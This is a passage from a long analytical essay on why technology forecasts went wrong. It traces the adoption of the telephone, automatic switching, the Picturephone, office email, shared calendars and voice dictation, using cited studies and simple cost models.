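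Preece was therefore right about the next ten years in Britain but wrong about the long run. He gave no date, so it is fair to judge him on both. Experts made similar mistakes about particular uses of the telephone. According to ProMarket, no well-informed telephone engineer in the 1910s seriously expected long-distance calls to become more than a luxury for the rich. That view was sensible at the prices of the time, but it depended on calls staying expensive.

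### The memo that Western Union didn't write

The most famous objection to the telephone is a memo, probably fake, dated November 1876. In it, a committee at Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, advises against buying Alexander Graham Bell's patent for $100,000. The committee calls the idea of a telephone in every home and business "idiotic on the face of it" and asks why anyone would use one when a messenger could take a written message to the telegraph office.

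IEEE Spectrum (1976), an engineering magazine, gave several reasons to doubt the memo. The memo addresses Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, a post he never held, it is unsigned, and its tone is far too shrill for a report to senior management. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which draws on research by the historian Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the text in newspapers or books before 1950. The text seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal whose contributor had combined two versions circulating among engineers in Boston. Even the evidence for the offer to sell the patent comes almost entirely from what Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, recalled decades later.

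Depew was involved, but as a railroad lawyer. Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's backer and future father-in-law, asked him to invest $10,000. By Depew's account, he consulted William Orton, the actual president of Western Union, who told him that the telephone was a toy and that if it turned out to have any value, Western Union would take the business away from Bell.

Orton was already preparing to do so. According to IEEE Spectrum, soon after Bell received his patent in March 1876, Orton put Thomas Edison on a $500-a-month retainer to turn the telephone into a commercial product. By the end of 1877 Western Union had bought rival patents and founded its own telephone company, which opened exchanges and undercut Bell's prices. Western Union left the business in 1879, when it was fighting a patent suit and an attack by the financier Jay Gould. In return it received a fifth of Bell's telephone rental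 royalties for 17 years, a total of almost $7 million.

Depew was remembering a conversation from about fifty years earlier, so the exact words are doubtful. Western Union, the largest telegraph company, was paying Edison to improve the telephone at the time, which is better evidence of what Orton believed. An incumbent has reasons to exaggerate the obstacles facing a competitor, especially when talking to the competitor's investors. A forecaster who relied only on telegraph executives' public remarks would have wrongly concluded that the industry saw no future in the telephone.

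The memo is popular because it suggests that people who doubt new technologies are usually wrong. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and experts in a field did no better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. For example, some journalists and reformers had expected the telephone to defeat crime.

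Evans concludes in *Not even wrong* that calling something a toy has no predictive value, and neither does replying that people always say that. He compares the Wright brothers' airplane, which flew about 200 meters, with the Bell Rocket Belt, which kept a person in the air for 21 seconds. The airplane could improve quickly, but the belt burned almost a liter of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight would have required the wearer to carry nearly two tonnes of fuel. Evans recommends asking what would have to change for a technology to succeed, and whether that change is possible. For the telephone to replace Preece's errand boys, it had to become cheaper and clearer and more people had to own one, all of which was possible in 1879.

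### Replacing the operator

By the 1920s Bell's company had become AT&T, the largest private employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were telephone operators. A caller told an operator who they wanted to reach. The operator plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines, or passed the request to a colleague who could.

In 1889, Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. In later versions, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to the right line. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to use the invention. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and AT&T replaced its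 last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

AT&T had the money, the technical knowledge and a factory that made its equipment, but it had designed the rest of its business around operators. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets that clerks used to prepare bills. They also looked up numbers, helped confused callers and dealt with emergencies. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and telephone numbers on the assumption that an operator would answer.

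Telephone numbers were one obstacle to introducing dial service. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. The company then had to issue new telephones and directories, and use newspapers, radio, movie previews and live demonstrations to teach the public to dial. It also had to rewire exchanges, and sometimes put up new buildings for them. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. In the months before a changeover, AT&T also had to recruit operators for jobs that were about to disappear.

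Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a company might reject a machine that does one job better than a person. Each activity, such as billing, combines a task of its own with switching. The cost of the activity is

g = 1 − ½α(s + b) − βm

where s is 1 if a machine does the switching and 0 if a person does, and b is the same for the billing task. The last variable, m, is 1 if both tasks use the same method and 0 if they don't. The saving from automating both tasks is α, and β is the saving from having two methods that fit together.

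If α is 0.20 and β is 0.15, the activity costs 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 when people do both tasks. If the company automates only the switching, it saves 0.10 on that task but loses the 0.15 saving from the good fit, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65, but the company then has to pay to convert every activity that depends on switching. Automating the switching alone saves money only if ½α is greater than β.

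The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate α or β for AT&T. Their evidence that the rest of the business had to change comes from company records and census data. When a city of up to 100,000 people switched to dial telephones, the number of operators fell by almost half, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. These employment changes fit the explanation, but they can't show how much each complementary change delayed the switch.

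Friction doesn't explain all of the delay, because automatic equipment was not good enough for much of the first thirty years. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. According to a company history from 1937, manual switching was already "fast, accurate, and dependable" in exchanges of almost every size. Automatic equipment took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. AT&T began recommending it for big cities in 1917, and the first installation followed two years later.

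The remaining sixty years had more to do with the size of towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 100 subscribers have 4,950 and 45,000 have more than a billion. Manual switching became harder as cities grew, because operators had to know more exchanges and pass more calls to one another. In the early twentieth century AT&T feared that it would eventually need to hire most of the young women in American cities as operators.

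Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching as roughly proportional to the number of possible connections. In a network of Q telephones, a machine that lowers the cost per connection from c to c′ saves about (c − c′)Q²/2, so the savings are a hundred times as large in a network ten times the size. This probably overstates the difference, because operators handled only the calls people made, not every possible connection. But larger cities tended to adopt automatic switching earlier, which fits the idea that savings grow faster than network size. Of the 50 largest cities in the study, 98% had at least some automatic switching by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

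So the date by which AT&T had replaced most operators depends on what one counts. Most telephones had dials about twenty years after Norfolk changed over, and AT&T spent most of the next four decades converting small towns, where it saved little. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it finally changed over. People who feared for operators' jobs also misjudged the timing. Around 1940, congressional hearings on unemployment raised the prospect that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years," but that took another 38 years.

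Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly explains its slowness, since the rules rewarded it for investing in equipment, which it could use to justify higher prices. State-owned telephone services were no quicker. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991. But none of these organizations faced much competition, so the comparison can't show how fast a competitive industry would have moved.

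### The Picturephone

AT&T made the opposite mistake with video calls and expected customers far too soon. It showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. Customers made 71 calls in the first six months, according to Flashbak, and none in the last year before the booths closed in 1970.

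AT&T tried again in June 1970, launching a model for offices and homes in Pittsburgh. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* gives the company's forecasts: 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. AT&T had spent an estimated $500 million on the system, according to Digital Trends (2020).

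The Picturephone needed three pairs of wires, where an ordinary telephone needed one, and an amplifier for every mile of line. It could not make long-distance calls. Subscribers could call only people who had bought the same expensive machine, and the Picturephone never approached critical mass. Pittsburgh's 33 sets allowed only 528 possible pairings.

Other objections concerned how people wanted to live and work. Big Think recounts a warning in the *Atlanta Journal* that people would have to look presentable and keep their homes tidy from early morning until late at night, in case someone called. Some writers disliked having to control their expressions during a long call. Others feared that bosses and spouses would use the picture to monitor people. A simpler difficulty was that most calls worked well without a picture.

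Price and wiring would have been enough to make the Picturephone fail, so its failure doesn't show whether the objections about privacy and appearance mattered. Cheaper technology later made it possible to judge those objections separately. Laptops and phones came with cameras, and broadband carried video over connections that people already paid for. By the mid-2010s, most office workers in rich countries could make a video call at almost no extra cost, and so could the people they wanted to see. Yet many office workers still held their meetings in person or by ordinary telephone.

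In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, and video meetings became routine within weeks. The Picturephone's fiftieth anniversary fell that June. The mayor of Pittsburgh and the chairman of the aluminum company Alcoa, whose predecessors had made the first call, had planned to repeat it on original sets running modern software. Digital Trends reports that they spoke over Zoom instead because of the pandemic.

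Video meetings grew suddenly in April 2020, when cameras and networks were hardly better than a year earlier, so a leap in capability cannot explain the growth. Much of what had held video meetings back was habit and the expectation that important meetings took place in person. The pandemic broke the habit, but it also made meeting in person dangerous or illegal, so people may have adopted a method they would otherwise have been right to avoid. The number of meetings that stayed online after offices reopened is therefore better evidence of how much habit had mattered than the number that moved online in 2020.

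The objections to being seen have also lasted better than the objections about cost. People still tidy the room behind them for video calls, and many turn off the camera or hide the background. As with the telephone's interruptions, they found ways to limit the nuisance and used the technology anyway.

A critic in 1970 who said that nobody wanted to be seen on the telephone would have looked right for decades, but mainly because video calls were too expensive. Similarly, an observer who blamed southern farmers looked right while they had no suitable seed. A critic who blamed the price of video calls would have predicted that they would spread as soon as it fell, which was several years too early. A good forecaster had to consider both obstacles and estimate separately how long each would last.

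### The same four questions, three outcomes

The table puts the four questions from the first section to the three technologies.

| Question | Telephone | Automatic switching | Picturephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the obstacle lie in the technology or in the institution? | Mostly the technology, plus licenses and landowners in Britain | Both: poor early machines, then a business designed around operators | Mostly the technology, because of its price and wiring |
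| Can one person adopt alone? | No, the other person needs a telephone too | No, a whole exchange changes over | No, the other person needs a set too |
| Is the old method still good enough? | Yes for many people in 1879, less so as more people subscribed | Not in large cities, but yes in small towns | Yes, an ordinary call was enough |
| Can newcomers bypass incumbents? | Yes, Bell bypassed the telegraph companies | In part: independent companies used the switch first, but AT&T dominated the market | Not until calls could travel over the internet |

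Nobody could adopt the telephone, the Picturephone or automatic switching entirely alone, so the need for others to take part doesn't explain why their fates differed. The quality of the old method explains more. A telephone call gave the caller an immediate answer, which a messenger or telegram could not, and the telephone became more useful with each new subscriber. The Picturephone added a face to a conversation that people could already have. Automatic switching made a large difference in Chicago and very little on Catalina, and AT&T adopted it in roughly that order.

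Whether an objection holds can also change while the technology stays the same. Manual switching became less practical as cities grew, as did meeting in person during the pandemic. A forecaster who studies only the new technology will miss such changes. One who looked more widely could easily have foreseen the growth of cities, but not the date of the pandemic.

The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Independent companies used Strowger's switch years before AT&T did. Some operated in cities such as Chicago, but many ran small rural exchanges, where it was hard to keep an operator on duty all night. The rural companies adopted the switch to offer service they could not otherwise provide, and cared less about the savings AT&T sought in big cities. But AT&T served almost 80% of American telephones by 1932, so the independents had little effect on total adoption. More competition might not have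 helped much either. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research finding that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns, apparently because each plant sold too little to recover the cost. A newcomer can ignore an incumbent's old equipment and habits, but it still needs enough customers to pay for the new equipment.

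## Why did email spread through offices when other office systems stalled?

Researchers were using email in the early 1970s on the ARPANET, a computer network funded by the US Department of Defense. About thirty years later, two in five American workers used email or the internet at work. Companies bought shared calendars and project-management software in the same period, often for the same machines, but most employees ignored these tools for years.

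EDP Analyzer's *The Automated Office* (1978), a trade report for data-processing managers, describes a disagreement over whether managers would use office systems at all. Enthusiasts pointed out that managers spent 40% of their time on mail, telephone calls and business travel, and that 72% of calls failed to reach the right person on the first try. Cynics replied that nobody could force managers "to type instead of talk" and that managers would block any system that exposed their inefficiency. Many designers partly agreed with the cynics and were working on push-button consoles and voice terminals for people who would refuse to use a keyboard. Planners at the oil company Exxon were worried about compatibility, because word-processing terminals could exchange text only with machines of the same kind.

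The objections about typing were still common several years later. In the early 1980s, Time's *Computers* described a Florida chief executive who had his staff retype computer reports on white paper before he would look at them. Mervyn Weich, a senior vice president of the retailer Zayre, gave a more practical reason for avoiding the terminal: "My assistant is easier to work with." In January 1983, Time's *The Computer Moves In* reported that some senior officials thought keyboard work demeaning. *Office Automation Opportunities* (1985), a British publication, said the office revolution had "proved much easier to write about than to achieve." *Managers at the Keyboard* (1986) found that many executives had a computer on their desk but that their secretary usually used it.

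These accounts were mostly accurate. Weich could get an answer faster by asking an assistant than by typing queries into a 1982 terminal. But some managers were already typing. EDP Analyzer (1977) lists them among the people who used messages many times a day on the ARPA Net. At the Information Sciences Institute in California, which ran one of the network's main computer centers, all 85 employees had a terminal, and messages had replaced most memos and letters. Computing researchers are not typical office workers, but unlike Weich, they also had thousands of people to write to.

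### Enough people to write to

In *Toward a "Critical Mass" Theory of Interactive Media* (1987), the information systems researcher Lynne Markus explained why early users of technologies like email depend on later ones. Each new user of email, the telephone or the fax machine makes the technology more valuable to everyone else, according to a summary of the theory by the technology-forecasting firm TFI (1998). A spreadsheet, by contrast, is as useful to its first owner as to its millionth. An interactive technology spreads to nearly everyone in a community if enough people follow the early users, but if too few do, the early users give up and almost no one is left using it.

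Suppose a company has 100 employees. Logging in and reading messages costs each user 30 minutes a week, and each colleague on the system saves that user one minute a week in missed calls and walks down the corridor. The net gain, in minutes a week, is

gain = (number of other users) − 30

With ten users, each reaches nine others and loses 21 minutes a week. Some stop logging in, which makes the system worse for the rest. With 50 users, each gains 19 minutes a week, and anyone who joins gains 20. If everyone joins, each gains 69. The same technology collapses if it has fewer users than the critical mass of about 30, and keeps growing if it has more.

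The same arithmetic shows why Exxon's planners had reason to fear incompatible systems. If 50 people use email, but on two incompatible systems of 25, each user reaches only 24 others and loses six minutes a week. Both systems fail, although a single system with all 50 people would have grown. *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (Palen and Grudin, 2003) describes large high-tech firms in the 1980s whose staff worked on a mixture of mainframes, minicomputers and small clusters of PCs, with no email between these systems.

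A small group can also get started alone if its members need each other enough. In a team of 12 where each member saves every other member five minutes a week, each user gains 55 minutes and loses 30, whatever the rest of the company does. This helps explain why email took hold first among researchers who collaborated at a distance. The example leaves out "message discipline," the habit of reading one's messages regularly, which Markus considered an important condition. Writing to a colleague who never opens their account saves no time.

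### Typing where people used to talk

Even on a network that reached everyone, email lacked the tone of voice, facial expressions and immediate replies that make a medium "rich". According to information richness theory, sensible managers use rich media for messages that people could interpret in several ways, such as criticism of a colleague's work, and lean media for plain messages, such as the time of a meeting. In a field study by Daft et al. (1987), middle and upper managers preferred rich media for ambiguous messages, as the theory predicted, and the data suggested that high performers matched the medium to the message more carefully than low performers did. On this evidence, good managers would use email for little besides routine notices.

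In *Electronic Mail as the Medium of Managerial Choice*, Markus (1994) tested that prediction, using several methods to compare what managers thought of each medium with how they used it. Their opinions roughly fitted the theory, but they used email more than it predicted. Effective senior managers used email heavily, even for messages open to interpretation. Markus attributed this to social processes, including sponsorship by senior people and the way newcomers learn what is normal. For example, if a department head answers questions by email, staff soon learn to email their questions.

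Markus expected such habits to differ between organizations, so the result does not mean that managers everywhere would have adopted email. But a survey of attitudes could have misled a forecaster, because the managers used email even though they agreed it was a poor substitute for conversation.

Email also carried messages that nobody would have delivered in person. *Reducing Social Context Cues*, which used questionnaires and actual messages to study a Fortune 500 company, found that much of the information in the company's email would not have been sent through any other medium. The Information Sciences Institute also reported that its staff communicated more in total after some calls and conversations moved to the terminal. Critics were right that a conversation is richer than an email, but many emails did not replace a conversation.

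### Who does the extra work?

All group software needs many users, so critical mass alone cannot explain why email did better than the rest. Another part of the explanation comes from Grudin (1988), who argued in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* that products for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) fail when they require extra work from people who get no direct benefit.

His main example was automatic meeting scheduling. A manager lists the people who should attend, and the software searches their electronic calendars for a time when all of them are free. This saves the manager time, but it works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar, which most subordinates would not otherwise have done. If they leave it empty, the software treats them as free all week and books meetings that clash with their other plans. Even if everyone had kept a calendar, subordinates who called no meetings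 would still have been doing the work for someone else's benefit. The Pakistani cutters who slowed down to save their employer's leather were in a similar position.

A company that spends millions on an inventory system will rewrite job descriptions to make it succeed. Grudin thought no company would do that for a calendar. He also explained that firms kept developing such products because the managers who approved them could imagine using the software themselves and overlooked the work it would create for others.

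Forcing people to take part could make things worse. Grudin retells a colleague's account of a project-management system. When an employee reported a serious problem, the system requested progress reports for the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the system flagged their inactivity, they wrote small programs that opened files and changed the dates, so that they appeared to be using it. The company eventually withdrew the system.

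Email largely avoided this difficulty because people who receive messages also send them, so everyone shares the work and the benefit. Grudin warned that email might be "more the exception than the rule," and six years later he wrote in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* that few other group products had done as well.

The burden of email was never perfectly equal, since one person can copy a message to fifty others in a second. In 1978, some people worried that employees would clutter their superiors' files with copies. Pew Internet & American Life Project's *Email at Work* classed about a fifth of those who used email at work in 2002 as power emailers, and 68% of this group spent more than two hours a day on it. Email was a burden, as the telephone's interruptions had been, but by then anyone who gave it up would have lost touch with most of their colleagues.

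### The calendar, ten years later

Grudin's objection to shared calendars was correct when he made it. At one company that had developed an early electronic calendar, only about one in four non-managers used it. In a 1991 survey cited by Palen and Grudin, group calendars were the most widely available of ten kinds of group software, but respondents thought they were the least likely to have a significant impact.

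By the mid-1990s, at least 75% of employees at Microsoft and Sun Microsystems used shared calendars, and most of them kept their calendars up to date. Palen and Grudin interviewed 17 people at the two companies, then sent surveys to about 3,000 at each. Because people who didn't use the calendar were less likely to reply, Palen and Grudin based the 75% on respondents' estimates of how many of their colleagues used it.

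Employees started using the calendar software without orders from senior management, partly because it had become useful to ordinary employees. It reminded them of appointments, a feature that 93% of Microsoft's developers considered important, compared with 60% of its administrative assistants. At Microsoft it was also the only way to book a conference room, which 57% of respondents gave as a reason for starting. Everyone at the companies was also now on one network and had the same calendar software.

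Email helped the calendar spread. Meeting requests arrived as messages, so people without a calendar kept seeing what they were missing, and 74% of respondents at Microsoft said these messages had influenced their decision to start using one. Once most people had joined, those who hadn't became a nuisance to their colleagues. At Microsoft, 70% of respondents said their colleagues put pressure on them to use the calendar, and only 25% said management did.

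In 1988 Grudin was too pessimistic in doubting that this kind of software could succeed if employees were free to ignore it. But he had also proposed remedies, which included reducing the extra work, giving every user a direct benefit and adding room bookings, and the products of the 1990s did all of these. A forecaster could therefore have used his explanation to decide what to watch for.

It was easier for a calendar to succeed at Microsoft and Sun because each had written the software its staff used. Shared calendars were still uncommon elsewhere. In October 2003, 56.8% of Americans who used a computer at work used it for a calendar or scheduling, according to PLANSPONSOR, a news service about employee benefits. That was just under a third of all workers, and the figure includes people who kept a calendar only for themselves.

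### How many people used email at work?

In 1991 the Electronic Mail Association, a trade group, counted 8.9 million email users in about 2,000 of the largest American companies. Later surveys of the whole workforce appear to disagree with one another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) and *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) both put the share of workers who used the internet or email on the job at about two in five. MediaPost's *57 Million eMailers At The Office* reports Pew's figure for 2002 as over 60%.

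| Date | People using email or the internet at work | Share of workers | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 52 million | 39% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| October 2002 | 57 million (email only) | 61% | Pew |
| October 2003 | 58 million | 42% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Spring 2008 | not given | 62% | Pew |

The surveys' estimates of the number of people are close, but their percentages differ because Pew's imply a workforce of about 94 million, while the Bureau's imply between 135 and 139 million. Pew's 57 million would also be about two in five of the Bureau's workforce. A forecaster who compared percentages across the two surveys could have wrongly inferred a surge in 2002 and a collapse in 2003.

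The fastest growth came just before these surveys. Pew found that the number of workers with internet access at work rose from under 30 million in March 2000 to over 57 million in October 2002, and nearly all of them used email. Pew's figure for the share of workers using the internet or email at work then hardly changed for six years. Benton's *Most working Americans now use the Internet or email at their jobs* (2008) puts it at 62%, based on a survey of 1,000 workers with a margin of error of four points. The share levelled off partly because many jobs did not involve a computer. In 2003, about 45% of workers did not use one at work, and three-quarters of those who did used the internet or email.

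### More email, more paper

Electronic messages should have reduced offices' need for paper. *Time* suggested in 1983 that electronic message systems "could eventually make paper obsolete." The Information Sciences Institute had already come close in 1978, when its staff printed documents mainly for people outside the network and to make final copies of research papers.

Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper reported in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002) that introducing email increased an organization's paper use by an average of 40%. Email made it easy to send a document to twenty people, and many of them printed it. They could spread printed pages across a desk, write in the margins and carry them into a meeting, which was awkward to do with the screens of the time. Cheap printers became common in the same years, so email was probably not the only cause.

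The forecast went wrong because offices used paper for both delivery and reading. Email took over delivery, but people still preferred to read on paper. In 2008 *The Economist* reported that American office workers had been using less paper since 2001, and credited a younger generation who had grown up with computers and felt less need to print. By that account, the obstacle was largely habit, which changed as younger workers replaced older ones.

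### Clifford Stoll's bad afternoon online

In February 1995, *Newsweek* published an essay by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used computer networks for two decades. He had spent 15 minutes sorting through useless files online, trying to find the date of the Battle of Trafalgar. He noted that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, that reading a book on a computer was a chore, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He concluded that people would not soon buy books and newspapers online.

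Stoll described the internet of 1995 fairly, but he assumed it would always lack a good search engine and secure payment. Both were engineering problems, and solving them would make someone rich. Amazon began selling books online in July 1995, and Google, founded three years later, made his search for Trafalgar easy. Stoll later called the essay a howler.

He also argued that a computer could not replace a good teacher and that online contact was a poor substitute for meeting people, and many people still agree. He complained that laptops were unpleasant for reading books, and they remained so for more than a decade. Offices kept printing for the same reason.

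### Email, calendars and paper compared

| Question | Email | Shared calendars | Replacing paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the obstacle lie in the technology or in the institution? | Mostly the technology: few terminals and incompatible systems | Both: poor software, and staff who had to do the work for their managers | Mostly the technology at first (screens), then habit |
| Can one person adopt alone? | No, but a close-knit team can | Not in the 1980s; by the 1990s, yes, for reminders | Mostly, for their own reading |
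| Is the old method still good enough? | Not for people who kept missing each other's calls | Yes for staff who called few meetings | Yes, paper was better for reading and making notes |
| Can newcomers bypass incumbents? | Yes, the Information Sciences Institute used it from its founding | Yes, new firms can build their habits around the software | In part, since other organizations still send paper |

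Paper doesn't fit well with the idea that changes spread more easily when people can adopt them alone. Anyone could have stopped printing without asking a colleague, yet paper use kept rising, while email spread even though it needed other people to use it too. Being able to adopt a change alone makes little difference when the old method is more pleasant to use.

For calendars, the answer to the second question changed between 1988 and 1995. In 1988, an employee who kept an electronic calendar mostly helped whoever called the meetings. By 1995, reminders gave employees a reason to keep one even if nobody else did, and each employee who started made it easier for colleagues to schedule meetings.

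## Why have voice interfaces taken so long to enter offices?

An office worker can start dictating at any time, using the microphone already in most laptops, whether or not colleagues do the same. People speak about three times as fast as they type. Yet office workers kept typing through decades of predictions that speech would replace the keyboard. For most of that time, speech recognition made too many mistakes. By about 2016 it could handle ordinary sentences, but most offices ignored it for several more years, so some objections to it must have had little to do with accuracy.

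### Half of all searches by 2020

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. In 1997, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates expected speech to become a standard way of using a computer within ten years. In 2008, he expected that within five years people would speak more of their internet searches than they typed. All three dates passed with most people still typing. Both men knew the technology well, since Kurzweil had founded a speech-recognition company in 1982 and Microsoft employed speech researchers, but they overestimated how many people would want to use it.

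The most repeated forecast was that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020. Marketers usually credited it to the measurement company comScore, as did the polling firm YouGov. But comScore told the search consultant Brodie Clark that it had never published the forecast and that it came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In *AI Expert Predicts Half of Web Searches Will Soon be Speech*, Price (2014) quotes Ng as expecting that within five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images."

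Ng's forecast changed as people repeated it. SISTRIX, a search-software company, found that the analyst Mary Meeker had quoted him in her widely read report on internet trends. In November 2016 someone tweeted from a conference that comScore expected half of searches to be by voice, and the marketing agency Edit repeated the claim. By then the forecast no longer mentioned image searches, and its date had moved from 2019 to 2020. Most people also left out Ng's starting point. According to Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search*, Ng said that about 10% of searches on Baidu, a search engine used mainly in China, were already by voice in 2014.

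Growth from 10% to 50% in five years is a logistic growth rate of about 0.44 per year, assuming a ceiling of 100%. Kansas farmers adopted hybrid corn at almost the same rate, so the speed was plausible. The riskier assumption was the high ceiling, which implied that people would usually rather speak a search than type it.

ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* puts voice's actual share of searches at perhaps 13% in 2019. This is weak evidence, because ICS-digital is a marketing agency and attributes the figure only to "some estimations." The article also reports an Adobe survey in which 48% of American adults used voice for web searches. The two figures are compatible if many people occasionally spoke a search and typed the rest.

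### One word in five

John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, argued in his 1969 letter *Whither Speech Recognition?* that a machine could not type out ordinary speech unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker does. He was right that the problem was much harder than enthusiasts believed. But systems trained on very large amounts of recorded speech eventually produced good transcripts without anything like a native speaker's understanding.

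*Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post from around 2010 on the programmer Jeff Atwood's blog Coding Horror, reports that accuracy on unrestricted speech reached about 80% in 2001 and was no better in 2006, while human transcribers got 96% to 98% of words right. Computers did far better with a small vocabulary, such as spoken digits. When Atwood searched by voice for "balloon boy" on his iPhone, he got results for "blue boy." He thought correcting every third or fourth word of a transcript would be worse than typing it from scratch.

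His post also contains evidence of progress. In 2004, Mike Bliss read a poem to his computer, which turned "it tries to understand" into "it tries to oven." He repeated the test in 2008, after training the software on his voice for five minutes, and it got all but two words right. Transcribing someone who reads slowly to software trained on that person's voice is much easier than transcribing a stranger talking freely, so both descriptions of the technology could be accurate.

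The cost of an error depends on how long it takes to fix. Suppose someone dictates 100 words at 150 words a minute, which takes 40 seconds, and then spends five seconds finding and correcting each mistake. The total time in seconds is

time = 40 + 5 × (number of errors)

Typing 100 words at 50 words a minute takes 120 seconds. If dictating them takes 40 seconds and correcting each error takes five, dictation is faster only if it makes fewer than 16 errors per 100 words. If each correction takes ten seconds, it must make fewer than eight.

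*Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1999 study in which people copied text at 13.6 words a minute by speech and 32.5 with a keyboard and mouse. When people tried to correct mistakes by voice, the computer sometimes misrecognized the correction, and they had to correct that too. In another early study, seven of eight new users gave up speech recognition within six months.

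The table applies the five-second formula to three error rates from different periods. The first comes from Coding Horror and the second from an experiment by Ruan and colleagues. The third, for one of OpenAI's transcription models, comes from Huxiu's *语音输入崛起* (2026), a Chinese article on the rise of voice input.

| Period | Words wrong | Conditions | Seconds per 100 words, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
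| 2001 and 2006 | about 20% | Unrestricted speech | 140 |
| 2016 | 4.4% | Students reading short English phrases in a quiet room | 62 |
| 2026 | 2.5% | Reported rate for an OpenAI model | 53 |
| Typing at 50 words a minute | | | 120 |

The tests differ too much to show an exact trend, and everyday results are worse than the best test results. A journalist at Android Authority who dictated for several weeks estimated 90% to 95% accuracy, or 65 to 90 seconds per 100 words. But the calculation suggests that most of the gain in speed had come by 2016. Halving the error rate again saves only about ten more seconds per 100 words, so accuracy alone poorly explains why offices suddenly became interested in dictation in 2025 and 2026.

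### Three times as fast as typing

Ruan and colleagues tested speech input under nearly ideal conditions. The participants were 48 university students, half of them native speakers of English and half of Mandarin. In a quiet room, each student copied 50 short phrases into an iPhone by typing and another 50 by speaking to Deep Speech 2, Baidu's recognition system. In English, the students entered 153 words a minute by speaking and 52 by typing. In Mandarin, they entered 123 by speaking and 43 by typing. The error rate in the finished text was slightly higher for speech, at 1.3% compared with 0.8% for typing. Two of the five researchers worked for Baidu at the time, but the difference in speed is too large for a small bias to explain.

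Office workers mostly compose text, which takes longer than copying it. Suppose a manager takes ten minutes to write a 200-word email, with four minutes spent typing at 50 words a minute and six deciding what to write. Dictating at 150 words a minute would cut the four minutes to 80 seconds, saving about a quarter of the total time. But if speaking makes the deciding take 45% longer, the manager saves nothing.

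The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2000 that speaking interferes with thinking because people use some of the same memory and attention to produce speech as to solve problems. He thought typing leaves more of both free. Ruan and colleagues accepted that composing text might give different results from copying it, but chose copying to measure speech and typing at their best.

Speech is also awkward for revising text and for finding a particular passage. Atwood pointed out that a voicemail takes longer to go through than an email because a listener can't skim it. In his spreadsheet example, a user who wants to say "total this column" first has to explain which column, and could have clicked on it by then. Even the students in the 2016 experiment spent 86% of their correction time on the keyboard when fixing their dictation.

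Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa avoided most of these difficulties. Someone who asks for a timer or the weather says a few words, often alone at home or in a car, and has nothing to edit afterwards. The popularity of these assistants was therefore weak evidence that people would dictate contracts at their desks.

In a shared office, people at nearby desks have to listen to anyone using a voice interface. Atwood imagined a whole floor of people talking to their computers and wondered whether everyone would end up "hoarse and deaf." A review that Ruan and colleagues cite found that users worried about privacy and confidentiality when others were present. As with the shared calendars of the 1980s, the burden falls on people who don't get the benefit, because the neighbors hear the noise but only the speaker works faster.

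Some managers in the early 1980s refused to use a keyboard, but email gave almost everyone in an office a reason to learn to type. Dictation offered people who could already type a moderate gain in speed, but to get it they would have had to change a habit and annoy their colleagues.

People in China started using voice input earlier, according to Huxiu, possibly because typing in Mandarin is harder. In the 2016 experiment, speech was about 2.9 times as fast as typing in both Mandarin and English, so speed can't explain the difference. But Mandarin typists made and corrected far more mistakes than English typists (17.7% compared with 4.7%), because they spell out the sound of a word and then choose among characters that share it. They also rated their keyboard the most demanding of the four methods. If this explains the earlier adoption, Ng's starting figure came from a country where people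 had more reason than most to avoid typing.

### The consulting room

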